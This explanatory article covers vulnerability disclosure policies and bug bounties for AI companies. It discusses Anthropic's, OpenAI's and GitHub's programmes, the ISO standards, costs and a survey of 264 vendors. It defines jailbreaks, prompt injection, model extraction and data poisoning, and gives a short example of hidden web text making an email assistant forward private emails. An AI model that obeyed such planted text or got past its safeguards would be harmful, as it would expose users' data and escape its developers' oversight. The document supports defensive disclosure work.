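# Vulnerability disclosure policies for AI systems

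## What a vulnerability disclosure policy is

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published document in which an organisation explains how outsiders can report a security flaw to it in confidence, what testing it permits and what it will do with the report. A vulnerability here is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for example by reading data or taking actions without permission. Software makers and government departments have had such policies for years. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have them too, both for their models and for the websites, accounts and networks around them.

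In security, a researcher (or "ethical hacker") is an outsider who looks for flaws in good faith in order to report them. In a typical case, one might be testing a chatbot company's website when she changes one number in a page's address and sees a stranger's saved conversation. She stops there and looks for someone to tell. In a standard folder on the company's web server, she finds security.txt, a short file with an address for reports, a link to the disclosure policy and an expiry date. The policy's scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it covers, includes saved conversations. The policy also contains a safe harbour, which is the company's promise not to take legal or other action against researchers who follow the policy.

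She submits the steps that reproduce the flaw through a web form and gets a reference number. Two days later someone writes back to thank her. The security staff then triage the report, an initial check of whether the flaw is real, new, in scope and urgent. It is all of these, so they pass it to the engineers. She and the company have agreed not to make the flaw public for a set period, called the embargo. When the engineers have repaired the page, they ask her to try her steps again, and the flaw no longer appears. The company publishes an advisory, a notice about the flaw and its fix, and credits her in it. She publishes her own account the same day. If customers had needed to install the fix themselves, the advisory would normally also include an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

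In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the organisation responsible and publishes only after the organisation has had time to fix it. The process can break down at any point, most simply because nobody answers. The researcher can then turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between researchers and organisations.

### The policy and the programme

The policy is a document, and it needs a disclosure programme behind it, meaning the people and process that receive and act on reports. Such a programme normally doesn't pay for reports; one that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Writing the document is the easy part. The model policy in the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a short guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), fills about two pages, and an organisation could adapt it in an afternoon. Someone must still read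 the inbox, find the engineer responsible for the faulty page and reply to the person who reported it.

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British co-authors, makes publishing a policy the first step in designing a programme. Companies do not always present the policy and the programme separately. OpenAI invites reports from hackers "acting in good faith" on its security page, then sends them to its bug bounty page for the detailed rules.

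All of this concerns inbound reports, which outsiders send to an organisation. Outbound policies govern how a company reports flaws that it or its models find in other people's software. Examples include OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

### How coordinated disclosure arose

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. If a flaw is kept secret from everyone but the vendor (the organisation responsible for fixing the product), customers cannot press for a fix, and an attacker who has found the same flaw can keep using it. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone as early as possible. This gives users the same information as attackers and embarrasses the vendor into acting, but it also gives unskilled attackers a method they could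 not have worked out themselves, often before a fix exists.

In November 1988, after the Morris worm had spread across the internet, the US defence research agency DARPA directed the creation of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh, now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC takes a report to the vendor privately and works towards a joint announcement. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw or cannot be found, CERT/CC has typically published the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor. The deadline matters as much as the privacy, because without it a vendor could keep a researcher quiet by never finishing a fix.

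Individual researchers had no such rule. According to *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), vendors took advantage of this by complaining that "we were never given a chance" or appealing to an unwritten standard of notice. Rain forest puppy, a hacker and security consultant, posted the policy as a written alternative on 12 June 2000 to Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws. It was one of the earliest written disclosure policies, and gave the vendor two days to make contact and then five more before publication. After more than 400 suggestions, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) replaced these with a single period of five working days.

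The vendor had those five days to answer the researcher, not to fix the problem. They were counted in the researcher's time zone, and an automatic reply did not count as an answer. If the vendor did not answer, the researcher should publish. If it did, it had to send a status update at least every five working days, and in return the researcher was to help reproduce the problem and delay publication while the vendor had feasible reasons for delay. Under the policy, a vendor that wanted longer technically had no right to any days at all. rain forest puppy expected credit for the discovery and strongly discouraged payment, which could look like extortion.

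A researcher wrote RFPolicy to set terms for vendors. Modern disclosure policies keep its structure, but vendors now write them and set the terms for researchers. The NCSC model policy, for example, keeps the five working days for a first response, but the organisation commits only to "aim to" keep the researcher informed of progress and asks the researcher not to enquire more than once every 14 days.

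Microsoft at first promoted the practice as "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, and later asked people to say "coordinated" instead. The older phrase is still in use. Anthropic, for example, calls its inbound policy a Responsible Disclosure Policy. The case for full disclosure did not disappear either. CISA warns vendors that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

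### The two ISO standards

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe the practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers "disclosure", which is how an organisation receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers "handling", the internal work between those two steps, which includes investigating and ranking a report, then developing and releasing a fix.

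"Disclosure" also has a narrower meaning, which causes much confusion. ISO/IEC (2020), which European standards bodies adopted unchanged, defines it as first telling a party about a vulnerability that the party seemed unaware of. By that definition, the researcher in the example disclosed the flaw when she filled in the web form, weeks before the public heard of it. People usually use "disclosure" to mean the later public announcement, but "publication" is a clearer word for that.

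The handling standard also requires a vendor to keep a second, internal policy for its own staff (ISO/IEC, 2019). This policy should name the departments and roles responsible at each stage, set a target schedule for fixes and include precautions against news of a flaw getting out early. It should also be compatible with the public policy, because a public promise to reply in five days is unreliable unless an internal document makes someone responsible for replying.

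Both standards are in their second editions. The current 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) dates from October 2018. ISO confirmed it in 2024 but has since listed it for revision, and on 8 October 2025 ISO/IEC added the revision project to its catalogue under a new title, "Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes". The current 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) dates from October 2019 and has awaited revision since 26 September 2025. Its replacement, "Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes", is a working draft for anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, whereas the 2019 edition is for vendors. Anyone writing a policy now should work from the 2018 and 2019 texts and plan to recheck the policy when the third editions appear.

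### The parts of a basic policy

A basic policy has four parts: a contact route, a scope, rules for testing and promises to the researcher. For contact, the NCSC recommends a dedicated email address or, preferably, a secure web form, which should accept anonymous reports. The policy should also say what a report needs to include. The model policy lists the flaw's location, its type and harmless steps to reproduce it.

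The model policy applies to any vulnerability a researcher is considering reporting, with a few exclusions. The organisation does not want reports of flaws that nobody could exploit, departures from "best practice" such as missing security headers, or weak encryption settings. Automated scanners produce such findings in bulk.

The rules for testing are mostly prohibitions. A researcher must not break the law, take more data than necessary, alter data, run destructive scans, overwhelm the service with requests, trick or physically attack staff, or demand money before revealing a flaw. The researcher must also delete any data obtained as soon as it is no longer needed, and no later than one month after the fix.

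In return, the organisation promises to respond within five working days and to tell the researcher when it has fixed the flaw. It aims to triage the report within ten working days. It offers no money. It welcomes requests to publish after the fix and asks the researcher to coordinate the release with it. Elsewhere in the toolkit, the NCSC advises organisations not to force researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

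Standards bodies and agencies differ over how much of this a policy must contain:

| Part of the policy | ISO/IEC 29147 | NCSC model policy | CISA guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact route | Required | Link or email address | Email, web platform or third party |
| Contents of a report | Recommended | Location, type, steps to reproduce | A stated minimum and a description of the ideal |
| Scope | Recommended | Any vulnerability, with exclusions | The widest possible |
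| Legal assurance | Optional | None | Safe harbour recommended |
| Timetable for publication | Optional | None; on request after the fix | Recommended |

The 2018 ISO/IEC standard requires a policy to include only one specific element, a way to contact the organisation. It leaves legal assurance and a timetable optional, although these are the elements that commit the organisation to something. A company can therefore meet the standard's minimum without telling a researcher whether it will sue her or when she may publish. By 2026, CISA and its partners were recommending that policies include both legal assurance and a timetable.

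### What AI changes

The hypothetical flaw at the chatbot company was an ordinary one that did not depend on the chatbot. The inherited disclosure practice fits less well when a report concerns the model itself. The broader category of AI flaws covers any reportable fault in an AI system, including unsafe behaviour that may not count as a security vulnerability.

Much of the difficulty concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests or add a classifier, a second program that screens requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them.

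A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so an input that fails on one try may succeed on the next. Ordinary practice relies on the same steps giving the same result. For example, the NCSC tells staff to check a report by following the researcher's steps. If a jailbreak works on one try in five, a single check will miss it four times out of five, and ten independent checks will all miss it about one time in nine.

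A fix may also be only partial. An engineer can eliminate a fault in a website's code that showed one customer another's conversation, but retraining a model or adding a classifier often makes a kind of attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. But fixing one jailbreak does not prevent others, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

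The hardest faults to classify are those that cause harm without breaching security. If planted text makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger, the system has leaked data, and the fault is clearly a vulnerability. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, no data has leaked, nobody has altered the system and the service is still running. The CVE programme's definition requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and such a jailbreak may harm none of them. The ISO/IEC definition is looser, covering behaviour that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy", and a developer could decide either way on whether its rules on harmful content are part of such a policy. Two companies could therefore receive the same report and disagree in good faith about whether it describes a vulnerability.

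One answer is to give such reports their own channel. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, AISI and the NCSC started from the NCSC toolkit and examined how far security practice carries over to safeguard bypasses. Professional Security reported that they proposed principles for "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes" and for paid equivalents. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

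## Choosing between an unpaid disclosure programme and a bug bounty

An organisation that wants outsiders to report flaws has to decide whether to pay them. An unpaid disclosure programme, such as the one the NCSC runs for its own websites, offers thanks and often public credit, while a bug bounty usually pays according to how serious the flaw is. Anyone can report to a public bounty. A private bounty is a third type, because only researchers the company has invited, or whose applications it has accepted, can report through it.

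| | Unpaid disclosure programme | Public bounty | Private bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | By severity, to the first reporter | By severity, often at higher rates |
| Who may take part | Anyone | Anyone, sometimes with limits on newcomers | Chosen researchers |
| Usual promises | A reply, a fix where feasible, safe harbour | The same, plus rules on rewards | The same, sometimes with early access or faster replies |
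| Confidentiality | Until the agreed publication date | Until the agreed publication date | Often a non-disclosure agreement with no end date |
| Reports | Fewer, of mixed quality | Many, most of them not worth paying for | Few, from people with a track record |
| Main cost | Staff time | Staff time and rewards | Rewards |
| Tends to attract | People who came across a flaw or want credit | People who look for flaws for income | Specialists |
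| Tends to deter | Specialists who need paid work | Researchers who expect to come second | Researchers who want to publish |

Individual programmes depart from these tendencies. An unpaid programme and a public bounty can have almost identical promises and confidentiality terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for example, replaced one with the other on a single day.

### Anthropic's move from unpaid to paid

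Until 7 May 2026, Anthropic ran an open, unpaid disclosure programme alongside its private bounties on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. That day, it posted the policy for its newly public bounty. About 15 minutes later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the unpaid programme was "no longer accepting submissions" and directed researchers to the bounty. Staff continued to triage reports already in the old queue.

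The two sets of terms share most of their wording. In both, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, to credit the researcher if she agrees, and not to sue anyone it judges to have acted in good faith. Both require a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited, and both require the researcher to keep the flaw private until Anthropic agrees in writing to publication. They also exclude nearly the same findings, from denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic) to missing security settings on cookies. Anthropic therefore added payment without demanding more secrecy or reducing researchers' legal protection.

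Anthropic added rules for dividing the money. When two people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns a reward. Several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty. A flaw in a product on preview or beta release counts as "non-core" for the first month. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company has to fix. An unpaid programme needs none of these rules, and each one can lead to disputes. For example, a researcher who has found five related flaws has a financial reason to insist that they have five causes.

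Jailbreaks stayed outside the programme throughout. Anthropic asks for them by email, but its documents give different addresses. The bounty policy lists the model bug bounty team's address, while Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 14 February 2025 and still on its website in July 2026, lists the user safety team's. Both addresses may well reach the right people, but a company that changes its programme should correct the older pages on the same day, because researchers cannot tell which page is current.

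### Anthropic's channels for jailbreaks

Anthropic was paying for jailbreaks long before it opened its security bounty to the public. In 2024 its invitation-only bounty for model safety problems offered up to $15,000 for breaking an unreleased safeguard system. In February 2025 it ran a week-long challenge on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats with the model and four teams shared $55,000, so most participants were unpaid. Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an improved system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

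The programme has since become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats from a protected model. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live classifiers attached, along with a list of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic bases the payment on how accurately and fully the jailbroken model answers those questions, which it grades with an internal scoring guide.

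Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the design of the classifiers or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. Secrecy about the questions is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from a public list what Anthropic most wants to protect. Critics have concentrated on the permanent ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks, which is harder to justify.

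The newest channel has almost the opposite terms. In mid-2026, when Anthropic restored public access to its Claude Fable 5 model, it launched a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the programme pays nothing, is open to anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

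| What the researcher has found | Where it goes | Who may report | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Anthropic's websites, apps or code | Public bounty | Anyone not under US sanctions | Yes | After Anthropic agrees the timing |
| A universal jailbreak for biological threats | Private bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with permission, even after a fix |
| A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Open programme | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing |
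| Another jailbreak or safety problem | Email | Anyone | None offered | No stated terms |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's different treatment of the two kinds of jailbreak to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber abilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could take reports. The timing fits this explanation. Another, less political explanation is that Anthropic wanted examples to test its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it published for comment in the same announcement, and a small private group would have supplied few.

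Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page that was online in January 2026, had a form on which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they complain that a researcher outside the bounties "has nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. But the form came with no promise of a reply, a reward or permission to publish, and a researcher with a dangerous finding could reasonably want all three.

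### Why a bounty still needs an open channel

The woman who changed one number in a web address and saw a stranger's conversation was not an invited researcher. If the chatbot company had run only a private bounty, she would have had to apply, wait for a decision and perhaps sign a non-disclosure agreement before she could report what she had seen. Most people in her position would instead email customer support, post about it or give up.

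A public bounty still misses some reports, though fewer. Some people will not open an account with a bounty platform, some have employers who forbid them to accept the money, and limits on newcomers can turn others away. Exclusions can also discourage reports, since a company writes them to avoid paying for certain findings but may still badly want to hear about one. For example, Anthropic's bounty excludes account takeovers, but that does not mean the company is uninterested in hearing from a customer who discovers that someone can take over accounts.

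A company that launches a bounty can easily continue open reporting by keeping its form or address and stating that it reads reports that do not qualify for a reward. Anthropic ended its separate unpaid programme in May 2026 without ending open reporting. Its security.txt file lists a direct submission form as the contact for reports, and the notice that closed the programme also linked to a form.

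### OpenAI's rewards

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. It excluded model safety issues, saying that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). In March 2025, it raised the maximum reward for exceptional critical findings to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the path to AGI*).

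OpenAI next raised its rewards in November 2026, mostly for ordinary reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional finding stayed at $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and adds a loyalty bonus that grows over five tiers. It also sets aside money for short campaigns on new features.

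OpenAI applied the new reward ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for, and made up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. If an increase covers only new reports, researchers who hear about it in advance have a reason to delay reporting a flaw. When GitHub cut its public rewards in July 2026, it kept the old rates for reports already in its queue, so researchers lost nothing by reporting early there either.

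By 2026 OpenAI had also softened its position on safety reports. On 25 March it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, put the top reward at $7,500, less than a tenth of the maximum for security vulnerabilities at the time. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps jailbreaks for biological weapons in a separate programme with selected participants and a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement covers every prompt, output and message.

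Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what researchers earn. The British security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the company received seven valid reports on that product in 2025 and paid $9,600 in total. The largest single reward was $2,000. The average reward is therefore a better basis for a company's budget than a competitor's advertised maximum.

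### The British proposal for safeguard programmes

In September 2025 Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI proposed applying the distinction between disclosure programmes and bounties to AI safeguards. They described an unpaid Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme that would pay for reports. Professional Security reported that the proposal drew on the NCSC's research and on AISI's work evaluating safeguards and helping to judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition to attack AI agents.

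Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the NCSC's main principles, including that the scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success. "Get the model to produce something harmful" is too vague, because two people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Anthropic's fixed list of biology questions comes much closer to the clarity needed.

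A developer should also review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it launches a programme. Otherwise it will spend its first months reading reports of problems its staff already know about, and under a bounty it will pay for them. Finally, reports should be easy to track and reproduce. For example, the developer can give each report a unique identifier and provide tools for copying and sharing. A link to the exact conversation is better evidence than a screenshot because a model's answers vary.

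Kate S and Kirk warned that triaging and managing reports could involve significant overheads, that a developer needs good basic security practices first, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open questions such as what incentives participants need and how public the programmes should be. Intigriti's *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* addressed the question of how public they should be in March 2026, though Intigriti sells bounty services and has a commercial interest in the answer.

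The proposal is a set of design principles and includes no results from a programme that followed them. Anthropic currently runs both types of programme. Its cyber jailbreak channel is a disclosure programme in the British sense and its biological one is a bounty, although Anthropic was already running jailbreak bounties before the proposal appeared.

### The argument over payment

The simplest argument for paying researchers is fairness, because a researcher may spend a week on a flaw that the company would otherwise have hired a consultant to look for. Payment also affects who takes part. In ITPro's *Industry welcomes the NCSC’s new Vulnerability Research Initiative*, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive supported an unpaid NCSC research scheme but warned that the lack of payment might leave fewer researchers willing to join.

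A bounty may also be unfair. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, called the work "speculative labour" in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, because the second person to find a flaw gets nothing for the same effort. Her objection is to how bounties pay, so it doesn't justify paying nothing. A company could partly address it by paying some researchers for their time or giving a small sum for a good duplicate report.

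The other argument for payment is that it competes with criminal buyers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market. A bounty can help even if it pays less than criminals do, because selling to criminals carries legal risk and many researchers would refuse at any price, so the bounty only has to persuade the few who are undecided.

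But someone willing to sell a flaw or use it illegally may also collect the bounty. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a researcher who used a pseudonym and reported a previously unknown flaw in one of its products. Its staff then searched older records and found that attackers had been exploiting the flaw before the report arrived. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's network address pointed to China, and the targets of the attacks fitted Chinese foreign policy interests. Sophos had a similar but weaker suspicion about a report in 2020. It has not proved a link in either case and stresses that most researchers act in good faith. If its suspicion about the 2022 report was right, Sophos paid an attacker for a flaw that he or his associates had already used.

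Noise is a much more common problem. After opening its public bounty in December 2017, Sophos received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343. The rest, roughly four in five, were duplicates, out of scope, mistaken or otherwise not worth a reward. One report was so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it before they realised the sender had made it up. AI-written reports have made the problem worse across the industry, and in January 2026 the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards.

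GitHub tried to reduce low-quality reports without ending payments by splitting its bounty programme in two from 27 July 2026 (GitHub, *Next chapter*, 2026). The public part pays a fixed $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. A permanent invitation-only part pays $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and $30,000 or more for the same levels. Researchers qualify for an invitation with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. People without a sufficient record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to the public part while they build one.

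The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards fell by at least half at every level. A critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. A newcomer whose first discovery is critical now gets $10,000 and an invitation to the private group, at least $20,000 less than an established researcher would get for the same report. Many will accept the lower reward to get in. But the public bounty is now least generous to newcomers with one excellent finding, and GitHub depends on them to replenish the private group.

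On balance, the case for payment is strongest for flaws that take rare skill to find and would do serious damage. It is weak for reports of missing settings or scanner output, which make up much of a public queue. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own programmes, and none of them ran paid and unpaid versions of the same programme side by side.

### An invented cost example

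The running cost of any of these programmes comes from a short sum:

annual cost = (reports × minutes per report ÷ 60 × hourly wage) + (valid reports × average reward)

An imaginary AI company has security staff who cost $75 an hour and spend 45 minutes on an average report. The figures below are also invented, except for two used for the public bounty. Those come from Sophos, which paid for about 19 in every 100 submissions, at an average of roughly $450.

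| | Unpaid programme | Public bounty | Private bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 200 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Cost of staff time | $11,250 | $56,250 | $3,375 |
| Valid reports | 30 | 190 | 30 |
| Average reward | None | $450 | $2,000 |
| Cost of rewards | None | $85,500 | $60,000 |
| Total | $11,250 | $141,750 | $63,375 |
| Cost per valid report | $375 | $746 | $2,113 |

For the public bounty, handling 1,000 reports at 45 minutes each takes 750 hours, which costs $56,250 at $75 an hour. Paying 190 rewards of $450 adds $85,500, for a total of $141,750. The private bounty costs $63,375, but the company still needs an open reporting channel beside it. Using the unpaid programme for this adds $11,250, which brings the total to $74,625.

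Suppose AI tools double the number of reports to the public bounty, but none of the extra reports are valid. Spending on rewards stays the same and staff time doubles, so the total cost rises to $198,000. Cutting rewards would reduce the extra staff cost only if it discouraged people from sending bad reports, as GitHub hopes it will.

The bottom row favours the unpaid programme, but it is the least reliable row in the table. It counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally, though one report may be worth the private bounty's whole budget. It also leaves out platform fees and the cost of repairs, and fixing 190 flaws could easily cost more than finding out about them.

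Jailbreak reports change the calculation most, because checking whether a model has given correct instructions for a biological weapon takes a specialist. If that specialist costs $200 an hour and needs four hours per report, 200 reports a year cost $160,000 before any rewards. That is more than the entire public bounty in the table, which shows why the British proposal warned about triage costs even for programmes that do not pay rewards.

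### Where to start

A start-up, charity or university laboratory should begin with an unpaid programme, and may never need anything else. It can start by setting up the dedicated address or web form that the NCSC recommends. The same applies to a business that builds its product on another company's model. Such a business should accept reports about its own website and accounts, and tell researchers where to report flaws in the model itself.

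A company with a growing product and a small security team should also start unpaid, then track for a few months how quickly it answers reports and fixes the problems they describe. If reports are piling up, a bounty will add to the backlog. If the team is keeping up and has fixed the weaknesses it knows about, a private bounty on the riskiest product is a sensible next step, because the company can control the volume by inviting a few people at a time. Sophos ran private bounties in 2015 and 2016 before opening its programme to the public, and it still uses them for products on early release.

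A public bounty suits a large company with many users, staff assigned to triage and enough money to pay promptly. The company should publish fixed rewards or narrow ranges, and keep a reporting form for people who don't want a reward.

A developer whose models could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks needs a separate disclosure arrangement for safeguards, however it handles vulnerabilities in its websites. It should first set up an open, unpaid channel, since anyone might find a dangerous jailbreak. Once it has hired someone who can judge whether the answers extracted from the model are correct, it can add a private bounty for the few specialists able to test the worst cases.

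## Deciding which systems and flaws are in scope

For an ordinary website, a list of web addresses defines most of a policy's scope, because almost everyone agrees that a page showing one customer another's records is faulty. Setting the scope for a chatbot is harder because people disagree about whether a false or offensive answer is a flaw and, if it is, whether a security team should deal with it.

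### From the network to the model's answers

An AI product has roughly four layers, and the people who can repair a fault differ from one layer to the next.

| Layer | What it contains | Typical flaw | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding network | Websites, accounts, cloud storage, programming interfaces | A database that anyone can open without a password | The company's own engineers |
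| Application and tools | Chat apps, coding assistants, connections to email and files | Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward private emails | The application's developer, sometimes with the model's developer |
| Model | Weights, training data, safeguards | A universal jailbreak | The model's developer |
| Outputs | Text, code and images | A false or offensive answer | The model's developer, usually through training and only in part |

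Any online business has the outermost layer, and Google defines the scope of its own by description. As of February 2025, its general reward rules covered in principle any web service of Google or another Alphabet company that handles "reasonably sensitive user data", and also named domains such as deepmind.com. A description covers a new website from the day it launches, whereas a list alone omits it until someone adds it. Anthropic's disclosure policy also uses a description, covering every internet-facing system that the company owns, operates or controls.

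The application layer matters most for agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or editing files. Flaws in this layer can often be fixed without changing the model. If planted text causes an email assistant to forward private messages, the application's developer can make the assistant ask the user before it writes to a new address. The model may still follow the planted text, but the messages won't go to a new address unless the user approves.

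A flaw in an agent can be hard to tell from the intended effect of a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it changes files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched on the mode responsible for this. It states in its bounty rules that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, which probably prevents many wasted reports.

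A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs some or all of a model from its answers to many queries. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts material into the training data to change how the model behaves. A business that rents its model from another company can add filters, but it has to pass reports of such flaws to the developer.

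Some reports involve two layers of a system. If someone copies a weights file from badly configured cloud storage, the company's model has been stolen, but the storage needs the repair. Sorting reports by the part that needs repair sends this one to the engineers who can fix it quickly.

### Systems that belong to someone else

A company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. A chatbot company might rent its help desk and payment page from different suppliers, and both might appear under its own web address. Anthropic excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls "even where under an Anthropic domain", and tells researchers to follow the third party's disclosure arrangements. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude third-party websites, and warn that these include some Google-branded services.

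A company has to exclude systems that its suppliers run, but researchers often can't tell who runs a page. The company can help by listing the addresses its suppliers run and by answering quickly when someone asks about one that isn't on the list.

Agents make the problem worse because testing an email assistant, for example, may involve the email provider, a calendar service and a stranger's website. Many assistants reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI requires anyone testing for MCP risks under its Safety Bug Bounty to comply with the terms of service of any third parties. Researchers can test most safely by setting up their own accounts and web page, planting the attack text there and attacking only themselves.

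"Out of scope" can refer to a kind of flaw or to a system, and a policy should keep the two meanings separate. A researcher who reports an excluded kind of flaw may simply go unpaid, but one who tests an excluded system may be breaking the law.

### What 264 AI companies publish

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh, is the fullest survey of these policies. It covers 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities and excludes those that only put a chatbot on their website. The researchers drew the sample from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and checked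 the company's own site.

The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the AI vendors, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% an unpaid programme. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or a similar contact. Model providers did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that have put growth ahead of security processes. They recommend that vendors at least publish an email address, which even a young company can do.

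The team collected 168 documents and sorted their contents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and prohibited actions. They then searched for passages about AI. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks, though 48% of model providers did. Two researchers separately labelled 100 of the 422 AI passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). One of them labelled the rest.

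From those labels, the study counted how often policies explicitly put a kind of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past authorisation checks | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
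| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Policies readily accept flaws that expose customers' data or the company's own model. They split almost evenly on harmful output, and mostly reject jailbreaks and false statements. A policy is also more likely to accept an AI flaw if it describes the flaw as a breach of a security rule, such as access to another customer's data, than if it describes the flaw by the name of a technique.

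The numbers are small, with only 11 mentions in the jailbreaking row, so a handful of rewritten policies could reverse that result. Some percentages in the study's text are also inconsistent. It gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17% in one place and 14% in another, and only 14% matches one in seven.

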